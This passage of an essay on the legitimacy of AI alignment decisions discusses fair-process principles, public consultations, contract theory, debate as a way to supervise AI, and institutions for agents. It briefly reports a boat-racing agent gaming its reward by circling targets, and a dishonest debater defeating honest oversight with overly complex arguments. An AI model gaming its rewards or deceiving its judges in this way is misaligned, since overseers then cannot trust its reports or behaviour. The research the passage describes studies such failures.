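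Lazar also thinks authority has to be public. In his example, a town has a computer secretly pick 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, she cannot show that she is a constable, so Lazar argues that the town has failed to give her any authority over you. A hidden booking limit would have the same defect, even if it were sensible.

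Lazar assumes that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation and doesn't try to prove it. Someone who thinks only results matter could object that patients care about seeing a doctor, not about who wrote the rule, but patients disagree about which results are best, and somebody needs the authority to settle that. Lazar accepts that a good enough purpose can sometimes justify unauthorised power, if there is no less objectionable way to achieve it. A nurse who ignored the booking rules during an outbreak might be right and still owe people an explanation.

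The company could object that it doesn't govern anyone, because patients are free to use another assistant. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) take this objection seriously in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, using the example of an assistant that refuses to buy meat. Its user isn't coerced if she can easily buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant, just as a vegan shop doesn't coerce its customers, but she may be if everyone has to shop through that assistant. Competition between differently aligned systems can therefore make authorisation less urgent, but it mainly protects users. A patient who loses her slot because other people's assistants book twice can't fix that by switching her own.

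### Principles from a fair process

People who can't agree on which principles are true might still agree on a fair way to choose some. Gabriel (2020) argued that theorists should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops this into an account of what AI should be aligned with. It rejects two common targets, the user's intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless", because they give too little guidance when several parties are involved and don't justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. AI systems should instead follow principles that come from a fair process. On this view, an assistant that double-books could be misaligned even if its patient wants it to, if a fair process would have forbidden the practice.

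Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. Any democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions that someone could reasonably reject, such as that votes should be equal, and its results are justified only if the procedure is.

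At the clinic, the vote could include this week's 300 patients or everyone in the district who might fall ill. Patients who come every week could have one vote, like everybody else, or more than one. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on work by the philosopher John Broome, defends the principle that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If Ann's claim to the last appointment were three times as strong as Ben's, a weighted lottery could give her a 75% chance of getting it. An ordinary vote could leave her with no chance, even though it treated every voter equally.

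Defenders of fair process can answer that moving a dispute from the rules to the procedure for choosing them may still be progress. Patients who disagree about booking rules may agree that nobody should buy votes, that people affected should be heard, and that a later vote can undo the result. That agreement would rule out some arrangements, such as a company deciding in secret. People also do not have to agree on a perfect procedure before they begin, since they can use an imperfect one to choose a better one.

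This answer works less well when people can predict who will win under each procedure. Committee members who had seen the 23 ballots would argue about the counting method just as they argued about the booking rule. They would do better to choose the method before anyone votes. The answer also fails people left out of the first round. If only current patients decide who may vote next time, the district's healthy residents may never get a vote, so they need somewhere else to complain, such as a court. Gabriel and Keeling's proposal gives developers a better target than their own opinions, but it can't by itself settle who has the right to run the process.

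People can agree on a principle that is too vague to be useful. Everyone may accept that a clinic should treat patients fairly, but someone still has to decide what that means in practice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) draws an analogy between judges and the people who rate a model's answers. Written principles conflict or leave gaps, and raters decide which principle takes priority, usually without anyone checking how. Whoever interprets the principles therefore needs some authority too.

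### When companies ask the public

Several groups of researchers have tested parts of a fair process. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested Rawls's idea that people choose fairer principles when they don't know their own position. Participants played a tree-harvesting game in which some players had fields full of trees and others had few. They chose whether an AI system would help where it would raise the total harvest most or help the worst-off players first. Participants who didn't know which field they would get were more likely to choose helping the worst-off than those who did know, and more likely to stand by their choice on reflection. The difference came from thinking more about fairness rather than from politics or attitudes to risk.

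This is encouraging because the method made participants less partial without anyone telling them what to think. But they chose between principles that the researchers had written, and agreeing to a principle in a game doesn't authorise a company to apply it to other people.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues let members of the public write a chatbot's principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to propose rules and vote on each other's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers merged the statements with broad support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own, and trained one model on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless,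 but the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in nine social categories. So public input doesn't have to make a model worse. The researchers still decided how to merge and reword the statements.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help people find common ground. Small groups in Britain gave their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for each group, and another program predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these rankings to pick a winner, with a voting method that can resolve circular majorities, and revised the statement after members criticised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. However,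 the mediators weren't professionals. The members also never talked to each other directly, so patients who approved the same statement about booking through such a system might still not know why their neighbours wanted a lottery.

OpenAI used public input in 2025 to revise its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. People in different countries ranked possible answers to difficult requests, and the company compared their rankings with what the document implied. The rankings mostly matched the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and declined or postponed other changes. Anthropic said it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on its 2026 constitution. Their feedback may have improved the document, but the process involved the public less than the company's 2023 experiment did.

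| Exercise | Who took part | What changed in an AI system | Who had the final word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weidinger and colleagues | 2,508 participants in five studies | Nothing outside the experiments | The researchers |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 American adults | A research model; Anthropic later gave Claude 3 one principle, on disability rights | Anthropic |
| Habermas Machine | 5,734 people in Britain, including an online citizens' assembly of 200 | Nothing outside the experiments | Participants ranked the statements, but nobody had to act on them |
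| OpenAI's Model Spec | Over 1,000 people around the world | Some passages of the Model Spec | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's constitution of 2026 | Outside experts and earlier models | The constitution used to train Claude | Anthropic |

These exercises show that large groups can give developers useful, reasonably coherent advice at modest cost. None of them obliged a company to do something it didn't want to do. Such consultation may improve a company's decisions, but it doesn't give the participants control over them. The wider literature is often vague even about who should be consulted. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers on making AI behave in socially desirable ways and found that many didn't clearly define whose judgements a system was supposed to reflect.

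### Who decides now

AI companies currently make most of these decisions. Anthropic's constitution gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say when the parties Claude serves disagree about safety. The document bases this on current laws and norms, which make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and not on any special wisdom of the company's. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build products on its models, then those of users.

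Both companies publish these documents, so people can read the rules and criticise them, which partly meets Lazar's requirement of publicity. But patients who lose out because of a rule can't vote out the people who wrote it or appeal to an independent body within the company. Legislatures could step in and mostly haven't, which could be taken as silent authorisation. That argument would be more convincing if legislators understood what the companies were deciding and could realistically overrule them. Otherwise, they may simply not have dealt with the issue yet.

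The European Union's AI Act shows that a legislature can decide some of these questions. The European Parliament passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and its first prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They ban, among other things, certain kinds of social scoring and harmful manipulation, as well as most software that infers employees' emotions at work. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because a legislature made these rules, companies cannot repeal them. But the rules leave a lot undecided, including whether a booking assistant may take two slots. They may also influence products used in countries whose citizens had no vote on the Act.

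### Five candidates for authority

The table compares the main candidates by whether the people affected have consented, what the candidates know, who can hold them to account, and how easy their mistakes are to undo.

| | Consent | Competence | Accountability | Reversing a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | From users at most | Know the systems best, but not what is fair | To owners, customers and courts | Quick, if the company wants to |
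| Users | Only their own | Know their own needs | Weak when they harm others | Easy for their own settings |
| Affected publics | Strong, if everyone can take part and the result binds | Know the effects, but need time and information | Weak, since nobody can vote out a randomly chosen panel | Easy if they meet again |
| Legislatures | From voters, but not from foreigners or future people | Uneven, though they can call on experts | To voters and courts | Slow, but there is a known procedure |
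| International bodies | From governments, some of them unelected | Can draw on experts from many countries | Remote from most people | Slow, since many states have to agree |

A large group can gain even more from independent judgement than the three judges did, so competence may not favour experts. If 101 patients judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time when each patient is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that this argument for majority voting also assumes there is a correct answer, and that experts could vote too. Experts could instead weigh rival moral theories by how likely each is to be true, which would at least be a principled way to handle uncertainty. Neither method would show that the experts had the right to impose their answer on the patients.

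Democracies leave some controversial decisions to unelected officials. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that we accept such decisions from public health officials because elected institutions oversee the officials, who can also give reasons that others may contest. They think it is more promising to hold AI systems accountable in this way than to involve more people in training them. Under a booking rule, for example, a patient could ask why she lost her slot and get the decision changed if the reasons were bad. Doing this well takes fewer people than a referendum, but someone must have the power to correct the company.

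Since no candidate does well on everything, it makes sense to divide the authority. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against monopolies. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), some of them employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. They distinguish guidance that a user has agreed to from guidance that experts impose on her. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) also favour many centres, but warn that these could become layers of software supervising other software. They want people to set each agent's objectives and record them, so that responsibility can be traced to a person.

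For the clinic, users could decide what concerns only themselves, such as which days suit them. The booking rule affects all the patients, so they should have a binding say in it, with doctors advising on need. A legislature could forbid discrimination and guarantee a right of appeal, because a majority of patients might otherwise vote to put an unpopular minority last. The company would then build the assistants to respect these rules and publish any limits it added. International agreements would matter much more for agents that trade or negotiate across borders than for one clinic. A system with many centres also needs courts, or something like them, for cases where two centres both claim the right to decide.

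Being able to reverse a decision matters more if agents are perfectly aligned, because they will carry out a mistaken rule as faithfully as a good one. The clinic could adopt each booking rule for four months, then let patients vote on replacing it with the alternative most of them prefer. With the three groups as they are, the current rule would lose every time. The lottery would replace first come, need would replace the lottery, and first come would replace need. Each group would have its favourite rule for a third of the year, which some patients might find fairer than any permanent winner and others would find exhausting.

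## Which questions are for engineers and which for other disciplines?

If a clinic changes its booking rule every four months, a simple division of labour would have patients and philosophers choose each rule, social scientists predict how people respond to it, and engineers build assistants that follow it. Each group could finish its part and hand the result to the next, and engineers would not need an opinion about who should see the doctor first.

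Some tasks do divide this cleanly. Once the clinic has decided that each patient may hold one booking, checking that the assistants obey the rule is a job for engineers, whatever anyone thinks of it. The division also keeps engineers from quietly deciding matters on which they have no special authority. It resembles Gabriel's distinction between the technical and normative parts of alignment, though Gabriel doubted that people could work on the two separately.

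### Where the simple division breaks down

Engineers' methods can favour some values over others. Suppose patients want the clinic's telephone assistant to be both quick and kind. To them, a minute saved is worth 1 point, and a minute spent reassuring a frightened caller is worth 2. Software can time every call but detects only 30% of kind acts. An assistant trained on these measurements gets 1 point for each minute it saves and, on average, 0.6 for each minute of reassurance, so it learns to be curt, even though the patients value reassurance more. If engineers halve the reward for speed, it learns to be kind.

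*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that it can be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, because the reward draws effort away from things that are harder to measure. A self-driving car may likewise need a weaker reward for speed than engineers could give it, so that it also learns to accommodate other drivers. Even if an assistant provably served the patients' goals, somebody would still have to ask patients how much speed they would give up. Patients had no reason to work that out before they knew what the software could measure.

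People also revise their goals once they see the results. Suppose the clinic introduces a lottery and finds that patients who lose three times in a row stop trying. Nobody had considered whether earlier losses should count, so the patients have to choose again, after the engineers have built the software and a social scientist has counted the people who gave up.

The effects also depend on the institution. A patient who loses the draw waits another day if the clinic draws lots every morning, but three months if it draws them once a season. An engineer who tested only the lottery software would get the same result in both cases.

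### How contracts cope with what nobody wrote down

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with goals that nobody can state completely. A complete contract would specify what the parties owe each other for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas. They compare such gaps with those in a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle round the targets without finishing the race.

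People leave gaps in contracts because they can't think of everything, because drafting takes time, or because a court couldn't verify some conditions. Engineers similarly overlook side effects, limit the time they spend on design, and don't know how to train a system to pursue some goals. Parties who expect to know more later may also leave gaps deliberately, planning to renegotiate or let a court decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard misspecified rewards as normal and largely unavoidable, not just the result of careless engineering.

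Suppose a woman is paid for each box she carries across a room, and there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes faces none of these consequences and knocks the vase over.

Courts fill gaps in contracts partly by asking what the parties would reasonably have agreed to and partly by looking at trade custom. American sales law generally requires a merchant's goods to be fit for their ordinary purpose, so the buyer can refuse rotten peas. It may also excuse a farmer whose crop fails, if the contract was for peas from his own fields.

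Some rules for filling gaps in contracts encourage people to share information. In the English case of Hadley v Baxendale (1854), a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the makers of a replacement. The carrier didn't have to pay for the lost profits, since he had no reason to expect that a delay would stop the mill. People who face unusual losses therefore have a reason to mention them beforehand. Social norms fill smaller gaps at less expense than courts, since few people would sue over something like a broken vase.

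Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want engineers to build robots that can predict which actions a community would penalise and count the penalty against those actions. They think giving robots a list of the community's norms would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, if the boxes contain medical supplies for injured people, the vase may not matter, unless those people consider it sacred. Predicting penalties requires research on groups as well as on individual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will also need special legal institutions to resolve unclear cases.

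A robot that could predict penalties would spare a neighbour's vase even if its principal didn't care about it. But it could predict them without knowing what is right. An agent that predicted the community's reactions perfectly could help landlords keep Ruth out of their district, so someone still has to judge which expectations should fill the gap.

Economists have a theory about who should make decisions that a contract doesn't cover. It gives control of an asset to the party for whom such decisions have the biggest effect on joint profit. That may suit two firms that share a factory. At the clinic, it might give control to the software company, because the company's decisions affect every patient, but that wouldn't make its authority legitimate.

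### Attempts to work together

Since the 1980s, computer scientists and social scientists in a field called *computer-supported cooperative work* have studied how software affects cooperation. In 1988, Jonathan Grudin explained why software for groups often failed. An automatic meeting scheduler, for example, mainly helps the people who call meetings, but it works only if everyone else keeps an electronic calendar. The others gain little from this extra work and may not do it. The same could happen on the hospital ward if nurses with fixed shifts had to keep their assistants informed so that others could swap shifts.

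The field still has its own conference. Jonker wants to revive this kind of work for AI, with social scientists studying the effects on cooperation and political philosophers asking which effects we should want. It is hard to show that his call led to any particular study. The experiments on groups that include machines address some of his empirical questions but do little to answer the normative ones.

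Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, wanted help with a narrower problem. Developers who train AI on people's judgements need those judgements to be good. In a method called *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that the honest system wins because it can expose its opponent's lies. Irving and Askell suspected that there might be a threshold of judging ability above which debate would help people overcome their biases and below which it would make their judgements worse.

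AI systems in 2019 couldn't debate well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed starting with human debaters. In their prototype, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and one of them had to lie about it. The judge saw only the rectangles the debaters drew on the image and one pixel that each debater revealed at the end. The honest debater usually won in informal play. But a judge could ruin the test by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to lie that quickly but an AI system might not. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists involved partly because they know how to design experiments that avoid such flaws.

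In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Irving and Askell said the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. The experiments that followed had mixed results. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that the honest one couldn't find the mistake. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

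So the proposal did lead to shared work, but the work was about how people can supervise AI rather than how AI changes relations between people. Irving and Askell also focused on one person's values at a time, because they thought that was hard enough.

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues had the wider aim of getting AI researchers to work with economists, political scientists, sociologists and others on four things cooperation requires: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. For example, a driver may let a self-driving car cross her lane if it can commit to moving on. The car needs to understand what she wants, tell her what it intends and give her a reason to believe it. An institution such as congestion pricing can help all drivers at once.

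This proposal had the most visible result, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which started in 2021 with $15 million and has since funded research and competitions in the field. The field also includes research on delegation games. But Dafoe and colleagues define the task as helping people and machines to improve their joint welfare, which they consider relatively well defined for a given situation and set of agents. Researchers who adopt this definition still need a theory of fairness for cases like Alma and Beth's pump, and must also decide whose welfare counts.

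### Saying what a system should be aligned to

Working together is difficult if researchers don't say what they mean by alignment. Dönmez and Falenska examined how often researchers define it, starting with 37,260 abstracts published between 2022 and August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. They used keywords to narrow these to 1,089 papers, then removed irrelevant topics, which left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts of those papers and found 497 about alignment, of which 281 dealt with text and with socially desirable behaviour.

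Dönmez and Falenska want such research to specify four things. A project on the clinic's assistants could do so as follows:

1. **The target behaviour.** Assistants don't exaggerate symptoms.
2. **The normative concept**, which is what the behaviour should be aligned to. Here, it is a norm of honesty among the clinic's patients, not one user's preferences.
3. **The method.** Researchers ask patients what they expect of each other, train the assistants accordingly, and compare their reports with doctors' findings.
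4. **The theory that justifies these choices.** Bicchieri's account of norms explains why researchers should ask both what patients think others do and what they think others approve of.

Dönmez and Falenska's annotators most often labelled the target behaviour "underspecified". Papers often didn't state the normative concept or confused it with the target, frequently left the relevant population unclear, and rarely used theory to justify their design. The annotators assigned targets from titles and abstracts, so some papers may have been clearer in the main text. But Dönmez and Falenska also closely read every paper on values, morality and culture, and found loose definitions there too.

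Of the 281 papers, 75 were on learning from preferences and feedback and 66 were on values, morality and culture. Preferences are easier to collect, but a patient's preference for an early appointment doesn't show what she thinks patients owe each other. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that a clear specification can't determine which norm an assistant should follow. But it would let a philosopher or patient see which norm the engineers had chosen and object to it.

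### Designing institutions for agents

An engineer who wants agents to share water or computing power could start with Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990). She compared communities that had shared a resource for generations with others that had failed. The successful ones tended to have these features:

- clear limits on the resource and on who may use it
- rules that suit local conditions
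- a say for users in changing the rules
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them
- penalties that start small and increase
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- freedom from outside interference in making their own rules
- several layers of organisation, if the resource is part of a larger system

The farmers' agents could deter breaches by threatening to draw water freely forever after the first one. But if each of the two water meters has a 1% chance of reporting a false breach on any night, the chance that cooperation survives 50 nights is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A modest fine for the first breach would help, because a faulty meter would then cost the farmers money without ending their cooperation.

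Törnberg combines Ostrom's work with research on organisations and on how groups acquire knowledge. He proposes seven principles for institutions of AI agents and applies them to a scientific journal whose authors and reviewers are agents.

| Principle | In the journal | A possible problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone contributes | Operators earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review | Superficial reviews |
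| Authority is accountable | Editors need a good record, and authors can appeal | Established editors gain too much power |
| Different jobs are separate | Reviewers assess whether a finding is sound, and others assess its importance | Poor coordination |
| Judgements are independent | Reviewers use different models and write before seeing other reviews | The models make the same mistakes anyway |
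| Criticism leads to correction | Publication is provisional, and replications earn rewards | Too many frivolous challenges |
| People set the direction | People choose research goals, and agents choose methods | Agents neglect unexpected discoveries |
| Rules can change | People revise the rules after experiments | Agents find ways round the new rules |

Törnberg wants to test such rules on matched populations of agents, which have the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. This is much easier with software than with human organisations such as hospitals. His experimental journal, MoltJournal, uses five of the principles. Testing every combination of them would take 2⁵ = 32 versions of the journal, or 320 trials with ten populations per version. The programme is still a proposal, and Törnberg has an interest in it because he runs the journal.

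These trials could show whether a rule works for the agents tested and how they exploit its loopholes. A hospital could try out a shift-swapping rule on agents before applying it to nurses. If the agents found a way to avoid every night shift, the hospital would know to revise the rule. But a rule that worked in the trial might still fail on a real ward, because agents don't get tired, have children to collect or remember a colleague's past kindness. Törnberg warns of the reverse problem, that rules developed for people may not work on agents.

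The trials also couldn't show what agents should try to achieve. Törnberg says that experiments can test whether agents keep to their objectives, but not whether the objectives are legitimate. Ostrom's distinction between levels of rules helps show where that question arises. *Operational* rules determine who gets an appointment, *collective-choice* rules determine who may change the operational rules, and *constitutional* rules determine who has that authority and how they get it. A trial could compare two versions of any of these rules, but it couldn't give anyone the right to choose between them.

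*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, shares Törnberg's view that individually aligned agents can do badly as a group. It concentrates on sanctions, because rules have no effect unless breaking them has consequences. Its central claim is that sanctions should be understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and that agents need ways to repair cooperation after it breaks down, not that agents need more punishment.

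Törnberg holds the agents roughly constant to isolate the effect of the rules, while the ICML paper proposes also varying the models, the make-up of the group, the resource and the way rules are enforced. Törnberg's design is better for finding out which of two rules works for a particular kind of agent. The ICML paper's design could show that a rule works for one company's agents but fails when a competitor's agents join. Törnberg also gives more attention to whether a group reaches correct conclusions, which matters more for a journal than for a water tank.

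### Can the normative work wait?

Someone might accept all this and still think that technical alignment should come first. If misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, preventing it is more urgent than improving a clinic's booking rule. Philosophers have also disagreed about fairness for centuries, and in ten years we will know more about what AI can do. Parties to a contract sometimes leave a term open because they expect to know more later.

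People who leave a gap in a contract usually know who will fill it later, and they have an arrangement for the meantime. The first contract also sets the terms on which they bargain over the next one. If a company's AI assistants book two appointment slots per patient for five years, users will see a limit of one as a loss, and debate about the rule will start from that view. When Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss waiting for better information about what to reward, they ask how risky it is to release a system before that information arrives. Their argument could therefore support delaying the product's release as well as postponing the philosophical questions.

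Irving and Askell thought that inaction would usually be a safe fallback when an AI system found that people disagreed. That makes sense for a single drastic decision, but a booking system can't wait until patients agree about fairness, because it has to allocate next week's appointments.

Some research will become impossible if it is postponed. To find out whether AI assistants change how nurses help each other, researchers need to observe the wards before the assistants arrive. Other questions can wait more safely, such as how to divide the benefits of a technology that nobody yet knows how to build. Engineers can reasonably give priority to preventing catastrophes, and most philosophers and sociologists couldn't do that engineering anyway. The two kinds of work compete for money, but postponing all normative work would leave decisions about present systems to whoever is building them.

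### Could capable AI do it for us?

AI could do a lot of the work, such as finding contradictions in a proposed rule, predicting who would be worse off under it, and collecting objections that the clinic's committee had missed. People could check much of this. For example, if an AI system reports that each of three booking rules loses a head-to-head vote to one of the others, anyone can recount the votes.

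Advice about fairness is harder to check. Researchers can test debate on stories because they know the right answers, but most disputes about fairness have no agreed answers. Judges might reward an argument because it appeals to their prejudices. If Irving and Askell's threshold exists, we would need social science to find out whether people were above it before relying on debate for moral questions.

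Delegating moral questions is harder to justify than trusting doctors whose reasoning we can't follow, because we can see whether a doctor's patients recover. We would have to judge a moral adviser's record by the same opinions we wanted it to improve. It could still earn some trust by giving arguments that changed people's minds and continued to convince them after they had heard the best replies. The case for relying on such an adviser would be much stronger than the case for obeying an unexplained verdict.

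Even excellent advice wouldn't settle who may act on it. On a poster for the ICML paper, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that people should have a say in the values of AI institutions for as long as they bear the consequences, even if AI can design and run those institutions. Patients could also vote to let an AI system choose their booking rule. That would authorise the system, but they would need to be able to reverse the decision, and somebody would have to tell the system what to aim for.

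### Matching questions to methods

Yasseri and colleagues match each discipline to a subject and methods. For example, psychologists use experiments to examine how individuals respond to AI, while sociologists use surveys, field studies and records of online behaviour to examine groups and societies. The table below extends this to questions that observation can't answer. Many practical problems raise questions from several rows, so the people working on them need to keep talking to each other after the software is in use.

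| Question | Example | Method that can answer it | Who can contribute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does an agent pursue the goals it was given? | Does the assistant obey the booking limit? | Proof, inspection and testing | Engineers |
| What happens when many agents interact? | Do they drain the tank? | Game theory, simulations and matched populations | Computer scientists and economists |
| How do people respond to AI? | Do patients exaggerate more through an assistant? | Controlled experiments | Psychologists and economists |
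| What do people expect and approve of? | Do patients object to bluffing about dates? | Surveys, interviews and observation | Sociologists and anthropologists |
| How do institutions change over years? | Do nurses stop helping each other? | Long field trials and historical comparison | Sociologists, historians and political scientists |
| What does existing law require? | Who pays for the broken vase? | Legal interpretation and court decisions | Lawyers and judges |
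| What do principles of fairness imply, and how well do they stand up to objections? | Should an unused well increase Beth's share? | Argument, counterexamples and proof | Philosophers and economists |
| Which defensible rule should a group adopt? | Should the clinic use need or a lottery? | A decision by a legitimate procedure, with a right of appeal | The people affected and those they authorise |
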